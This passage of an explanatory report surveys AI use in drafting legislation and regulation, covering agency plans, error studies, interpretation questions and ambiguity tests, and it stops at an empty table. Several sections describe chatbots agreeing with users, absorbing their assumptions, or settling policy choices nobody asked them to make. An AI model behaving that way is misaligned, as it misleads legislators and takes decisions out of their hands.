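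Staff members objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject as well as of statutes and court decisions. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so an oversight could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, leaving fewer people to do the checking that the presenter had assigned to staff. Skerry made the safety argument for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, quoting Zerzan's words about not needing a very good rule.

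The federal effort to write rules with AI may be smaller than Zerzan suggested. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of that effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to write rules with AI elsewhere, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing.

According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was unpublished at the time. The FAA has proposed several rules in 2026, on subjects such as emergency medical kits and the transport of firefighters. The dates, titles and comment deadlines listed in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* don't show whether the AI-drafted rule is among them.

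The debate has moved to how courts are likely to react. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker in February that a judge could strike down a rule if officials used AI to cut corners on required procedures. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported mounting concern in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials gave a similar warning in August, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The risk comes from agencies' legal duty to reason, which using a model doesn't necessarily breach. An official who decides what a rule should do and then has Gemini write up her reasons can defend them in court. If Gemini also supplies the reasons, she may have trouble showing that the agency considered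 the question.

### Explanatory notes, summaries and consultation replies

Drafting offices have mostly tried AI on text that doesn't change the law. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a system that writes first drafts of clause-by-clause explanatory notes. Stokel-Walker reports that the office explicitly linked the trial to concerns about over-reliance on AI and control of its data.

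Explanatory notes are a sensible place to start using AI, because a drafter can check each sentence against a clause that a lawyer has already written. The note could even expose a fault in the clause. If a model read the levy and explained that landlords pay according to the length of the contract, a drafter who meant the length of the stay would learn that "period" was unclear. But a person who drafted the clause can record in the note what she intended, while a model that sees only the clause can restate only what it appears to mean, so any drafting error would appear in both texts.

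Many legislators and their aides use models for summaries. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, told the Washington Examiner that aides treat a model like an intern, asking it to summarise reports or turn legislative text into talking points. Priestley uses one to reduce long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants, so a mistake in the summary could lead them to vote for a bill that doesn't do what they think it does.

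Italy's parliament has to deal with a very large number of amendments, so its Senate uses AI to group similar ones and flag possible filibusters. The Italian Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is adding an internal chatbot to Ulysses, its system for classifying legislative material, and making it easier for staff to use outside models.

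The British government has published more about an AI tool for consultations than about any AI tool for drafting. The consultation tool, Consult, sorts the public's replies into themes for officials to read. The government said that in a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Those checks remain important because the tool could file an unusual objection, such as one from a family that lets its home each August, under a common theme, and the officials who write the drafting instructions might then never learn about it.

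### Virginia, the UAE and the upkeep of old law

Governments also use AI to look for rules they could remove. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use a tool from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. The tool scans existing regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them, and Youngkin aimed to cut regulation by a third. According to McQue, Vulcan's platform can also propose new statutory or regulatory text with citations. She reported that the federal Education Department and a deregulation group in South Carolina had links with the company, but in a comment under her article, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied working with either.

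A target of cutting regulation by a third is a measurable proxy for reducing needless burdens, so it is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. An agency can meet the target by deleting requirements that nobody follows any more, which saves no money, or by deleting useful ones. A tool that quickly finds requirements to delete makes both easier.

A leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, went further by proposing to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. AI would also draft the repeal documents, which attorneys would then edit. Repeals are operative text too, so they can have unintended effects even though they look safer than new rules. If a city repealed an old ordinance containing the only definition of "dwelling", the levy would no longer have a definition of the term.

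The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plan. When its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, the government expected AI to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. A white paper it presented in Davos in January 2026 describes a "digital twin", a continuously updated, machine-readable copy of the country's statutes, regulations and case law. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, officials could use it to check how a proposed law would interact with existing ones, have AI draft new legislation within limits set by people, and track a law's effects once it is in force. The white paper prioritises clear and coherent legislation over speed, and requires an authorised person to stay in command at every critical point.

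All of this describes what the government intends. It has not published results showing whether laws now take less time to make or whether the system finds real conflicts. The plan to track laws' effects is the most interesting part for specification failures. A government that noticed within weeks that 30-day lets had become common could amend the levy before most landlords started using them. But it would need to track the right measure. If it tracked only the number of short lets, it would see that number fall and conclude that the levy was working.

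### Supporters' reasons and critics' replies

Speed matters most to legislators who would otherwise do without research. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI summaries to decide where to look, and her findings helped a colleague amend his bill. Drafts written without AI are also often less impressive than critics assume. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them. Roe said that legislators have long copied bills from other states and from interest groups.

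Cheaper drafting could also change which rules are worth writing. In the earlier example, a $10,000 definition for houseboats took 40 years to pay for itself. If a model cut the cost to $1,000, it would take four. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* predicts a similar shift in Congress, where legislators would use AI to write more detailed statutes and leave executive agencies less discretion. After *Loper Bright*, some legislators have a good reason to want that. But most of the $10,000 may pay for finding out how people use houseboats and deciding which ones the levy should cover. In that case, a model that only drafts the wording would save little. If the model also decided which houseboats to cover without being asked, the legislature would no longer be making that choice.

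Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that a model can help a legislator get from a blank page to a draft, but that it can't supply the policy judgment needed to make a law effective, because models only predict a sensible next word. That is weak evidence about the quality of the drafts, which people can judge directly. He also warned about overconfidence, and this concern seems stronger, because a busy reader can't easily tell which parts of a polished draft are doubtful. Priestley noticed that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is a danger because a legislator is usually looking for support for a bill she already wants.

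Some objections would apply even to excellent drafts. Calo worries that models trained on old laws will repeat old ways of drafting when a legislature should try something new. Priestley sees a serious risk that an AI company, which has an interest in how laws treat it, could tilt its model's suggestions. When she asked a model about the dangers of AI, however, the answer was more candid than she expected. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and consultant, objects that the public has no way to ask how or why lawmakers used the tools.

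Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI can't draft legislation "that you would want to enact into law". Odenbach disagrees. Coglianese suggests a test that would give better evidence than either opinion. Trained people and models would look for errors and inconsistencies in the same draft laws, and their results would be compared. No legislator or agency using AI for operative text appears to have published such a comparison. Britain's figures for Consult cover the time and cost of sorting replies, and Stokel-Walker gives no accuracy results for New Zealand's explanatory notes. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) is a white paper on how far models can help, but it is an outside study, and no government has publicly examined its own drafting pilot in the same way.

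A California lawmaker has proposed amending the state constitution to bar AI tools from drafting legislation, arguing that "AI is not the 4th branch of government" (WCBE, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026). The ban would need a workable definition of drafting. It would surely cover Odenbach's first drafts from Grok, but it is less clear whether it would cover Priestley's suggested revisions or the kind of grammar check Luna described. Enforcing the ban would be even harder, because a legislator could retype a chatbot's answer and nobody could tell from the text.

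## How AI drafting departs from what lawmakers want

Suppose a city councillor types "tax short-term lets to free up housing" into a chatbot and gets back this levy: "A person who lets a dwelling for a period of fewer than 30 days shall pay a levy of 10 per cent of the rent." She specified a tax on short-term lets and its purpose. The rest came from the model, including the 30-day threshold, the 10 per cent rate and who pays.

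### Choices the request left open

To draft the levy from the request, the model had to settle each of these points, either explicitly or by omission.

| Choice | The example levy | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whoever lets the dwelling | The guest, or the booking website |
| Which homes | Any "dwelling", undefined | Only whole flats that nobody lives in |
| How to measure a let | Its "period", undefined | The nights the guest actually stays |
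| How short is short | Fewer than 30 days | Fewer than 90 days |
| What to count | Each let separately | All of a flat's short lets in a year |
| What to tax | The rent | Everything the guest pays |
| Rate | 10 per cent | 25 per cent, or a fixed sum per night |
| How the tax stops | All at once, at 30 days | Gradually, as lets get longer |
| Exemptions | None | The owner's own home, for a few weeks a year |
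| Homes left empty | No tax | The same tax |
| Collection and penalties | Nothing | Monthly returns, with fines for late payment |
| Start | Nothing | After existing bookings end |
| Use of the money | Nothing | New housing |

None of the alternatives is obviously wrong, and some would do more for housing. Under the levy, an owner who stops letting to tourists can leave her flat empty and pay nothing. The rate may also decide whether the law works. A flat might earn $21,000 a year from tourists and $18,000 from a tenant. Ignoring running costs, a 10 per cent levy cuts the tourist income to $18,900, which is still more than a tenant would pay. A 15 per cent levy cuts it to $17,850, which is less. If a drafter had asked the councillor for a rate, she might have looked up local rents. She has less reason to do so when the draft already includes a rate.

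In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) told the version of ChatGPT available in February 2024 to act as a legislator and draft a statute prohibiting the carrying of guns in public places. The eight-section draft they reproduce exempted private security guards on duty, let an unnamed authority grant further exemptions for purposes such as hunting, and allowed prison sentences without setting a maximum. It also defined a firearm as a device designed to expel a projectile by an explosive, a compressed gas or "any other mechanism", which would make it illegal for a child to carry a toy dart gun in a park. ChatGPT left marked blanks for the name of the state, the responsible authority and the starting date, but not for whether guards may carry guns or how long an offender may spend in prison.

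One remedy is to settle the policy before asking for text. TaxProf Blog suggests that Congress could recover some of its lost drafting expertise if staff used AI in a dialogue instead of asking once for a bill. A model could probably produce a table like the one above, but someone has to ask for it and then make the choices.

### Errors against existing law

A new law also has to fit existing law. Wade Ballou, who headed the House drafting office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose Congress wants to reward landlords for taking long-term tenants. For a landlord who pays tax at 22 per cent, a $1,000 credit cuts her tax by $1,000, but a $1,000 deduction cuts it by only $220. An exclusion, which leaves $1,000 of her income out of the calculation, also saves her $220, and may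 bring her under the income limit for some other benefit. A grant can reach her even if she owes no tax, but an agency needs the money and the authority to pay it.

The Next Web relays two more faults from Politico's report. A bill that defines "State" as the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Drafts also cite the wrong provisions. American bills often name a section of existing law and change words in it, so a bill with the wrong section number can amend the wrong law or none. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called incorrect references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

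These are examples, and nobody seems to have published a count of errors in AI-drafted bills. The closest measurements of wrong citations come from court documents. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations of court cases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If each citation has a chance $p$ of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a document with $n$ citations contains at least one is

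$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For 20 citations, that gives 22 per cent at the lowest error rate and 74 per cent at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the true figures should be somewhat lower.

Software can easily check that a cited provision exists, but checking that it supports what the text claims is harder. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which included a real authority cited for something it did not support. Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing. Six language models read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several rulings it was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and offered "none of these" as an option. The models picked a wrong ruling in 38 to 86 per cent of those cases. They were mostly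 small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better. But the test resembles a common drafting problem. If a councillor asks for the city's existing definition of "dwelling" and the city has none, a model may cite the closest thing it finds.

Other tests measure whether models can apply a statute correctly once they have it.

- Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, picked out 35 especially hard tax calculations. The best result was 44.4 per cent correct, with models up to GPT-5.2.
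- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that leading models made no mistakes on a simpler rule. On a rule with three levels of exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5-mini 75 per cent.
- *Law And Order* (2026) had newer models work out 51 tax returns from written instructions. GPT-6 scored anywhere from 38 to 88 per cent, depending on which of four measures the researchers used, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did about as well.

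Nested exceptions are common in real laws. The levy might exempt an owner's own home, except when she lets it for more than 60 nights a year, unless the extra guests are relatives. A model that misapplies such a chain may also misjudge the effect of a new exception. This weakness may not last. According to *Confidently Wrong*, Opus 4.6's score on the nested rule rose from 89.7 to 98.5 per cent between March and April under an unchanged model name. A drafting office's own test results can therefore go out of date without anyone telling the office.

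### Conformity to past statutes

Because models learn from existing laws, a model asked to draft a short-term rental law without being given a threshold will often use the one most common in similar laws. Thirty days is a likely choice because many American hotel taxes exempt guests who stay that long. But cities impose hotel taxes to raise money from visitors, and they did not choose the threshold to identify flats that could house a resident. If a councillor accepts it, landlords can avoid the new rule by using 30-day contracts.

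Kent Roe's method of asking a model the same question ten times can reveal some of these open choices. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends something similar in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. If ten drafts set thresholds between 14 and 90 days, the councillor learns that her request left the threshold open, though ten matching drafts would be much weaker evidence that her request had settled it.

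Researchers at George Mason University had ChatGPT and Grok analyse the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul how the Pentagon buys equipment, and suggest improvements. A panel of experts reviewed the results and feared that staff would come to favour small adjustments over bold reforms, because models are good at refining what already exists. The experiment did not test whether this would happen.

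Conformity has advantages too, because courts have often already decided what familiar wording means. People also copy text, and Schneier on Security describes research which found that the state legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most from other states and lobbyists. But a legislator who borrows a bill from Vermont knows its source and can ask how it worked there, whereas a model's draft may combine phrases from many statutes without naming any of them.

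### Drafts that look finished

A person's rough draft has gaps, margin notes and clumsy sentences that show a reviewer where its author was unsure. A model's draft lacks these signs, which adds to Coglianese's worry about overconfidence. Ascher warns that the polish can encourage automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output. He also quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor, on the effect on authors: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

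Two studies of other legal documents support part of this concern. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators read consumer complaints written by people and by models. They judged the drafts from Claude 3, a 2024 model, to be human-written as often as the drafts people wrote. Claude met the formal requirements very well, but the evaluators often praised the human drafts for strategy and attention to detail, a difference that a reader judging only form would have missed.

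Having a second model review the draft may not help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee and GPT-4o each marked the answers. Their marks for style and language were similar, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for legal content and logic, and largely overlooked the weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might mark more strictly.

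Neither study involved legislators, and it remains untested whether legislators read an AI draft less carefully than a human one. Ascher advises agencies to avoid using a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking that it fits every relevant decision means repeating most of the research. A bill full of unannounced choices takes just as long to check.

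### Other people's preferences, and more complicated laws

Some of a model's unannounced choices benefit particular people. A lobbyist for a booking website could ask a model for a levy that "protects responsible hosts" and get an exemption for anyone with five flats or fewer. Legislators would see the exemption but not the request that produced it. This can also happen without anyone planning it, because models tend to agree with their users and, over a long conversation, may come to treat a user's assumptions as established facts. Ascher therefore recommends that officials who review a model's output also see the prompts.

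Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, writing in Schneier on Security, share Priestley's worry that the supplier of a model could bias its drafts, though they report no case of this. They think the risks of AI-written law are not dramatically different from existing ones, since lobbyists already steer bills towards their clients. But it seems important that a bias in a popular model could affect drafts in dozens of legislatures, while a lobbyist has to persuade each one separately. Nobody could detect such a bias by reading a single bill.

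Sanders and Schneier base their prediction of more detailed statutes partly on a study of US laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, in which major laws passed under divided government were 65 per cent more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. A Congress that distrusts the president leaves the president's officials less discretion, so it must settle more details itself. The time this takes has always limited how much detail Congress can settle, and AI models weaken that limit.

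Extra detail can fill gaps, but it also gives provisions more chances to conflict. A law with $n$ provisions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 provisions and 19,900 for 200. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to identify the ones that are related. Sanders and Schneier hope AI will help with this too. In their example, an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters many times but leaves one out once, and a model can catch the omission. The results on nested exceptions suggest that models are less dependable when the problem lies in how provisions work together.

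### What a court looks for when nobody chose the words

When a provision is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature meant by it. If a model wrote the provision, perhaps nobody meant anything by those particular words.

Rabanos and Spaić distinguish a lawmaker's intention to make a law of some kind (type intention), to produce this particular text (token intention), and to change how people behave (causal intention). The councillor in Porto Alegre who had ChatGPT write an ordinance typed a 49-word request. He wanted an ordinance and wanted the city to stop charging residents for stolen water meters, but ChatGPT chose the wording, so on this analysis he had no token intention.

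Many legal philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that lawmakers make legislation on purpose and that interpreting it means looking for their intention. Rabanos and Spaić argue that a language model has no intentions and that the prompter's intentions do not extend to the words it produces. Together, these views would imply that the ordinance is not law and that judges have nothing to interpret, even though the council passed it and it took effect.

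Rabanos and Spaić conclude that the philosophers' premise is wrong, because a text can be law if people use it as law, whatever produced it. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and uses it to settle disputes. Someone later discovers that cats walking on typewriters produced the text and declares the law dead, but the rules still work as well as before.

A less drastic reply, which they take from the philosopher Francesca Poggi, is that adopting a text is enough. Legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and to treat the resulting text as law, but they need not agree on what it means. The Porto Alegre council had that intention when it voted, even though its members did not know who or what had written the text. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill in 2023, put a similar idea into the bill, which makes its human authors responsible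 for any errors.

The New Digest's *Congress.AI* tests this reply on a harder case. A staffer asks an AI program for legislation on some minor topic and pastes a dozen pages into a large bill. Nobody reads them, both houses pass the bill and the president signs it. The essay disputes the view, held by many people who discussed the case online, that the pages are plainly law because Congress followed the constitutional procedure. It cites Thomas Aquinas's definition of law as "an ordinance of reason" and argues that even an unread provision from a lobbyist, unlike these pages, came from somebody's reasoning. One reader answered that deciding what to ask for is also a judgment, so the difference is only one of degree. The essay treats AI drafts that Congress considers as less of a concern, and it would leave the remedy to Congress, not the courts.

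Adoption probably settles whether the text is law, since courts already enforce provisions that few legislators have read. It helps less in deciding what the text means. If a guest signs for 35 days under the levy and leaves after ten, a textualist judge asks how an ordinary reader would understand "period", so the author matters little. A purposivist can rely on the aim of freeing up housing, which favours counting the actual stay. Both would still lose some of the usual evidence about particular words. Courts often presume that a drafter who writes "rent" in one section and "payment" in the next meant two different things, but a model may have varied the word for no reason.

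AI drafting also makes mistakes in legislation harder to correct. Under Lord Nicholls's test, a British judge has to be sure that an oversight occurred and sure of what Parliament would have enacted without it. In Estonia, parliament's papers showed what the gambling tax was supposed to be. The only record behind an AI-written clause may be a one-line prompt that fits a dozen different texts, and a judge could reasonably doubt whether one member's prompt is evidence of what the whole legislature wanted.

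### Giving reasons for an AI-written regulation

American agencies must also explain their rules. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, lists the main grounds on which a court can find a rule arbitrary: the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one too implausible to put down to a difference of opinion.

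Suppose a federal agency issues the levy as a regulation, and Gemini writes in the preamble that the 30-day threshold separates tourists from residents. If the agency's own data show that a third of guests who stay 30 days are tourists, a court could strike down the rule because its explanation contradicts the evidence, regardless of who wrote the preamble.

A newer argument is that an agency acts unlawfully if its officials merely proofread a model's reasoning, even when the reasoning is good. Courts have insisted that the agency, not the computer, is responsible for a policy decision, and that an agency must fully defend any model it uses to support a rule. Ascher thinks the argument against rubber-stamping is reasonable but notes that no court has tested it.

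Proof would be the main obstacle. American courts normally review the agency's written record, and rarely let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision without strong evidence of bad faith. Readers can't tell from a well-written preamble who or what wrote it. However, in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. A challenger who obtained an agency's prompts might argue that its reasons were also contrived if no official had considered them. Ascher urges advocates to use court cases and comments on proposed rules to press agencies to disclose their use of AI.

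A rule could also fail because an AI summary of the public comments left out a significant one. Staff can't be certain that a summary is complete unless they read all the comments themselves. Ascher suggests trying the model on past rulemakings, where staff have already read the comments, to see what it misses.

Senior officials have always signed reasons that their subordinates wrote, so a court that took the argument against rubber-stamping too far would condemn ordinary practice. But a subordinate can usually explain where a claim came from, and the official can ask before signing.

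### How human drafters compare

People make most of these mistakes as well. TaxProf Blog points out that congressional staff got the distinctions Ballou listed wrong long before chatbots existed. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, offered tax credits for insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", although the federal government ran the exchange in many states. Opponents went to the Supreme Court over those four words, in a case that could have affected more than seven million people. In 2015 the Court held that the credits were available on both state and federal exchanges.

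AI may already do better than people at some research tasks. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. The answer key came from a survey that takes teams of government attorneys more than six months to compile. A research tool called STARA agreed with the key 83 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that the attorneys had often missed a provision, including self-employment programmes in five states. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. Because the researchers checked only the disagreements, they would not have noticed any mistakes that STARA shared with the attorneys. Some of them had also helped to develop STARA. The commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis scored 58 and 64 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that answering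 yes every time would have scored.

Automatic checkers also find mistakes that people overlook. Liu and colleagues tested one that looks up citations in legal databases, and it found several errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models were available. With GPT-5, it caught 84 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Demir found that accepting one model's answer only when a second, very cheap model agreed cut the share of wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent. It also raised the share of questions that people had to review unnecessarily from 3 to 12.7 per cent.

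There is much less evidence about drafting. In *LawFlow* (2025), a legal expert compared two AI-written business agreements with students' versions and preferred the AI's in one case, partly because it provided for the owners' children, which the student had neglected to do. The George Mason panel found the models' summaries and comparisons helpful, but thought the models were poor at interpreting the politics around the bill and could not always explain the gaps in their information.

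Nobody appears to have run this kind of comparison on bills. A good one would give the same instructions to professional drafters, legislative aides and several current models. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each draft would count the conflicts with existing law and the policy choices that the instructions had left open, and record how long each draft took to repair. The results for aides would matter most in places like Vermont, where many legislators have no paid staff, and the results for professionals would matter most in the US House. Drafting offices don't seem to publish error rates for human first drafts either, so even an exact error rate for Claude would not show whether it does worse than the aide who would otherwise have written the bill.

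## Testing a draft for ambiguity, gaps and contradictions

A drafting office can check a bill for faults before anyone votes on it, whether a person or an AI system wrote the text. In a reading test, several people or AI models apply the draft to the same cases, and the drafter looks for cases where they disagree. In formalisation, someone translates the draft into logic or program code, and a computer searches for cases where the rule gives no answer or two incompatible answers.

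### Measuring disagreement between readers

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn the reading test into a score. Each reader decides whether a rule permits a certain case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The researchers combine the two answers into one judgment. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment, from 0 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes), the disagreement about that case is

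$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}),$$

which is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's score is the average over all the cases. Suppose ten people decide whether the example levy applies to three lets.

| Case | Readers who apply the levy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A flat let for one week | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| A guest who signs for 35 days and leaves after ten | 6 of 10 | 0.96 |
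| A houseboat let for one week | 5 of 10 | 1 |

The average is 0.65. It falls to 0.33 if the drafter changes "a period of fewer than 30 days" to "fewer than 30 nights of actual stay" and everyone then agrees about the 35-day guest. The average is useful for comparing two versions of a clause on the same cases, but it means little by itself, because adding ten easy cases would have cut the original score to 0.15. The individual cases are probably more useful to the drafter, since she can see from them which word to change.

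Finding 30 people to read every clause would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried simulated readers. GPT-5 wrote the cases by taking pairs of competing rules and inventing situations that comply with one and break the other. It also invented the readers, in opposed pairs such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model then answered in each role, typically with 30 roles and 50 to 60 cases. The scores broadly matched the disagreement among real people on university speech rules, the only subject on which the researchers made that comparison.

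They also wrote some rules that sound clear but that readers interpret differently, and others that sound vague but that readers agree on. The simulated readers could distinguish the two kinds, but a model that simply rated each rule's ambiguity could not. This is a reason to be cautious about *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which had the model Llama 3.3 list vague terms, circular references and contradictory clauses in Greek laws. Asking a model directly can still reveal a conflict between two provisions, as it did when Luukas Ilves gave two models the Estonian casino tax, but it may miss a clause that only sounds clear.

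The closest evidence on whether a high score predicts real disputes comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes disagree about whether the event in the contract has happened. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal, in which a language model scored such contracts against a checklist for clarity. Given one contract that ended in dispute and one that didn't, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75 per cent of the time.

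### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

In a study, He and colleagues tested 56 rules for AI systems and also had a model repair them. The rules were adapted from principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

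The researchers then took five rules that caused especially strong disagreement. One model played 12 readers, each with a different method of legal interpretation, while another model proposed new wordings. The program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process until the gains became small. A duty to "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights became a ban on infringing them, and disagreement fell from 0.345 to 0.096, on a scale where 1 is an even split. Most people who compared the chosen rewordings with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, although a duty to respect something can require action that a ban on infringing it usually doesn't.

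He and colleagues warn that readers can agree on a meaning that the rule's makers didn't want. Readers can check a contract's length by looking at it, but they may argue about when a guest really left. A program that only minimises disagreement could therefore define the levy's "period" as the length of the contract, which would make the 30-day lease a reliable way to avoid paying. A reading test can also miss a drafting error. If the levy mistakenly covered lets of "more than 30 days", every reader might apply those words the same way.

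### Models' answers as evidence of meaning

Some judges and scholars have asked language models what a disputed text means. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that irrelevant details can change the answer, and that even a stable answer may measure something other than meaning.

Grimmelmann and colleagues examined a prenuptial agreement that treated the marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing ended the marriage under the agreement. An OpenAI model that two legal scholars had consulted favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both chose option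 A more than 90 per cent of the time, whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order, but swapping the spouses' names raised how often it immediately chose the second filing from 24 to 47 per cent.

Those models are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. The problem with agreement between models is harder to fix. GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed because both favored the answer labeled A, not because they interpreted the contract the same way.

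*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) answers part of this critique by testing models on contract questions that have a correct answer. For these questions, there is consensus that the aim is to find the term the parties would have written, and the paper identifies that term. Judges rarely have a known correct answer for a statute, but a drafter can ask the lawmakers what they want before they vote.

The drafter also needs less from the models than a judge does, because she treats their disagreement as a warning, not as evidence of what the law means. If two models differ over the 35-day guest only because of the order of the options, she loses a few minutes. False reassurance is more dangerous. Thirty simulated readers running on one model may share its blind spots, and He and colleagues found that models usually favour broad readings, which a textualist court might reject. A sensible test would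 shuffle the options, use models from several developers, tell some to follow the text and others the purpose, and include some human readers.

Asking one model once is a much weaker test for ambiguity. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" and got a yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT and got a no. Either answer alone would have hidden the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) contrasts this use of models with the work of a judge, who would set out the competing definitions, consider the policy at stake and give reasons for preferring one.

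### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published a program that expressed much of the British Nationality Act 1981 as logical rules. Given facts about a person's birth and parents, it could work out whether that person was a British citizen. One awkward provision presumes that a parent of a newborn found abandoned in the UK was a citizen or settled there "unless the contrary is shown". In ordinary logic, adding facts never overturns a proved conclusion, but this one must be withdrawn if the parents are found and neither qualifies.

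In default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a base rule holds unless an exception displaces it. Statutes often use this pattern. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) illustrates it with section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on selling one's home. The section caps the exemption at $250,000 and raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Further down, it withdraws the exemption from most people who used it in the previous two years, so someone who stops reading early can get the wrong answer.

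Programmers normally list special cases first and the general case last. To write section 121 that way, they would have to rearrange it, and lawyers would struggle to compare the program with the law. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers' help, keeps the law's order. The text of each provision appears with its code directly underneath, and an exception can be far from the rule it modifies. While translating French family benefits into Catala, the researchers found a bug in the government's official implementation.

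### A conflict between two exceptions to the levy

Suppose the city council adds two exceptions to the levy. The rate is 5 per cent in the owner's own home and 0 per cent in listed buildings, which are buildings with legal protection for their historic interest. In a notation close to Catala's, the rate for a short let is

$$\langle\, \text{own home}: 5\%,\;\; \text{listed}: 0\% \;\mid\; \text{true}: 10\% \,\rangle.$$

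The exceptions are to the left of the bar and the base rule is to the right. "True" means the base rule has no condition of its own. If no exception applies, the rate is 10 per cent. If exactly one applies, its rate replaces the base rate. If both apply, the program reports a conflict.

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that searches Catala programs for such conflicts. The search could proceed as follows for one-week lets at $700.

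| Run | Own home? | Listed? | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
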